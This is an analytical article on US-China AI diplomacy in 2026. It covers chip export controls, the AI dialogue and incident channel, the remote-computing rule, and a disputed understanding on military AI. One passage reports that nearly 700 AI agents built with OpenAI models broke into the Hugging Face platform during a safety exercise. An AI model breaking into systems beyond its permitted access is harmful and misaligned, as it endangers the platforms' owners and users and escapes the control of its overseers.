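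Chinese companies have found other sources of computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh's scepticism therefore seems better founded about the Chinese state than about Chinese companies. An American planner can reasonably reply that the state could take over a successful company's work.

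How soon AGI arrives also affects whether the controls are worth the hostility they cause. Suppose a complete cut-off reduces China's computing power from 100 to 60, but spurs its chipmakers to increase it by 60% a year instead of 40%. In a little under four years, China would have as much computing power as it would have had without the cut-off, and Washington would have lost its main means of pressure. If AGI arrived in two years and gave its owner a decisive advantage, the delay could be worth a great deal. If it took ten years, or spread gradually through the economy, the controls would have achieved little.

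American behaviour looks more like a race, at least in what officials say. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in AI. But private companies run the leading American projects too, and they would keep competing with one another even if China stopped.

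### The agreement of September 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would discuss AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (South China Morning Post, 2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks as the first such dialogue under Trump. Biden's officials had held one session with China in Geneva in 2024. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai had hoped for more than a "procedural breakthrough" and asked in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) whether the talks could lead to practical cooperation and risk management.

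Xi came to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they named the dialogue differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to the term "Super Intelligence", which Trump uses for AI in general. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, which was in effect a request to end the chip controls.

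Neither side said what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. This had already happened in the United States, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo said each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allowed, but that talking could still build confidence.

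In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings but that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

### The chip rule of 16 November

Within a week, the United States closed a gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting time on them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued the new rule. BIS (2026) dates its announcement 15 November, though most accounts give the 16th.

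According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also applies to companies from certain other countries, and it can cover chips already installed in a data centre. Separately, shipments of certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences.

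The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's top speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips of similar speed. A company just under the limit could repeat that training run in about five months, but it could not train a leading model of 2026 in any reasonable time.

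The announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign of a split inside the government. Bessent's department had therefore helped write the new restrictions while he was negotiating the incident channel. A government can want both a lead in AI and fewer accidents, but a Chinese official would find it hard to tell which aim took priority.

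### Shenzhen and the disputed understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, adds that Xi called for better coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Its account does not mention military decisions.

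Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on that. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, and the second might cover only the launch of a campaign. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. When Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their written accounts.

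The summit's friendliness was limited evidence. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", a weak assurance from a president with two years left. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change Washington's basic choice to compete.

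### Beijing's response

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the chip rule violated the presidents' understandings. The suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to end on 27 November, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Instead, it extended the suspension on 24 November.

In the spiral model, a government usually blames a rival's unwelcome move on hostility. But Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, blamed this American move partly on agencies with "different practices", and said that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Beijing also had other reasons for patience. Xi faces a party congress in 2027, and Trump had just helped bring back Jensen Huang, who favours selling chips to China, as Nvidia's chief executive. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing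 was separating the chip dispute from the trade truce but keeping "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

China announced its export controls on legged robots on 30 November, to take effect on 29 December. The commerce ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, and said it had informed countries with which it holds export control talks. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called the move tit for tat for American restrictions on foreign robots in July. On the day of China's announcement, American agencies warned companies that their staff could be prosecuted or barred from leaving China under new Chinese regulations. Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie* reports that the warning carried no sanctions, but that a former official saw it as a way to gain leverage over China's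 mineral controls.

### What each step could teach the other side

| Step | Reassurance or pressure | What the other side can learn |
|---|---|---|
| **AI dialogue and incident channel** | Reassurance, as the start of a limited security regime | Little about aims, since even a greedy state wants to avoid accidents |
| **Human involvement in military decisions** | Reassurance, as a norm of competition | Very little until both sides write it down and agree on its scope |
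| **Licences for the H200** | A concession with limits | Washington will trade some of its lead for money or calm |
| **Remote computing rule** | Pressure | Washington will tighten controls during a truce |
| **Longer pause on mineral controls** | Restraint, with a threat in reserve | Beijing will absorb a blow when it values the truce, at least for a while |
| **Robot export controls** | Pressure, with advance notice | Beijing will restrict technologies in which it leads |

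Both countries seem to act from a mixture of fear and greed. China has aims it would pursue even if it felt safe, above all in Taiwan, but it also has good reason to fear being cut off from technology. The United States fears Chinese military power, but it also wants to lead for the sake of leading. In AI, the security dilemma explains more than greed does, because each country would want computing power and an independent supply of chips even if it had no wish to expand. Building them is therefore poor evidence of aggression. They can still be dangerous, since China could use the same computing power in a war over Taiwan.

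Van Evera asks whether a concession would help the rival take more. By that test, Washington has reason to be cautious about selling its best chips, which would strengthen China broadly, unlike an incident channel or a rule about military decisions. But further controls may convince Beijing that it will be punished however it behaves, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Washington could reduce that risk by saying what it will keep selling and which Chinese actions would bring new limits.

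Each government could learn more about the other's intentions as they use the incident channel. A government that promptly reported a serious failure in one of its laboratories would reveal a weakness, and perhaps a capability, to its main rival. A state only playing for time would have less reason to make such a report. Triolo warns that the channel's survival depends on how well it protects such information.

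Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the German market report *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). As of early December, they had not published a definition of an AI incident or a text on military decisions. Several parts of the trade truce, including the pause on China's broader rare earth controls, expire on 10 January 2027.
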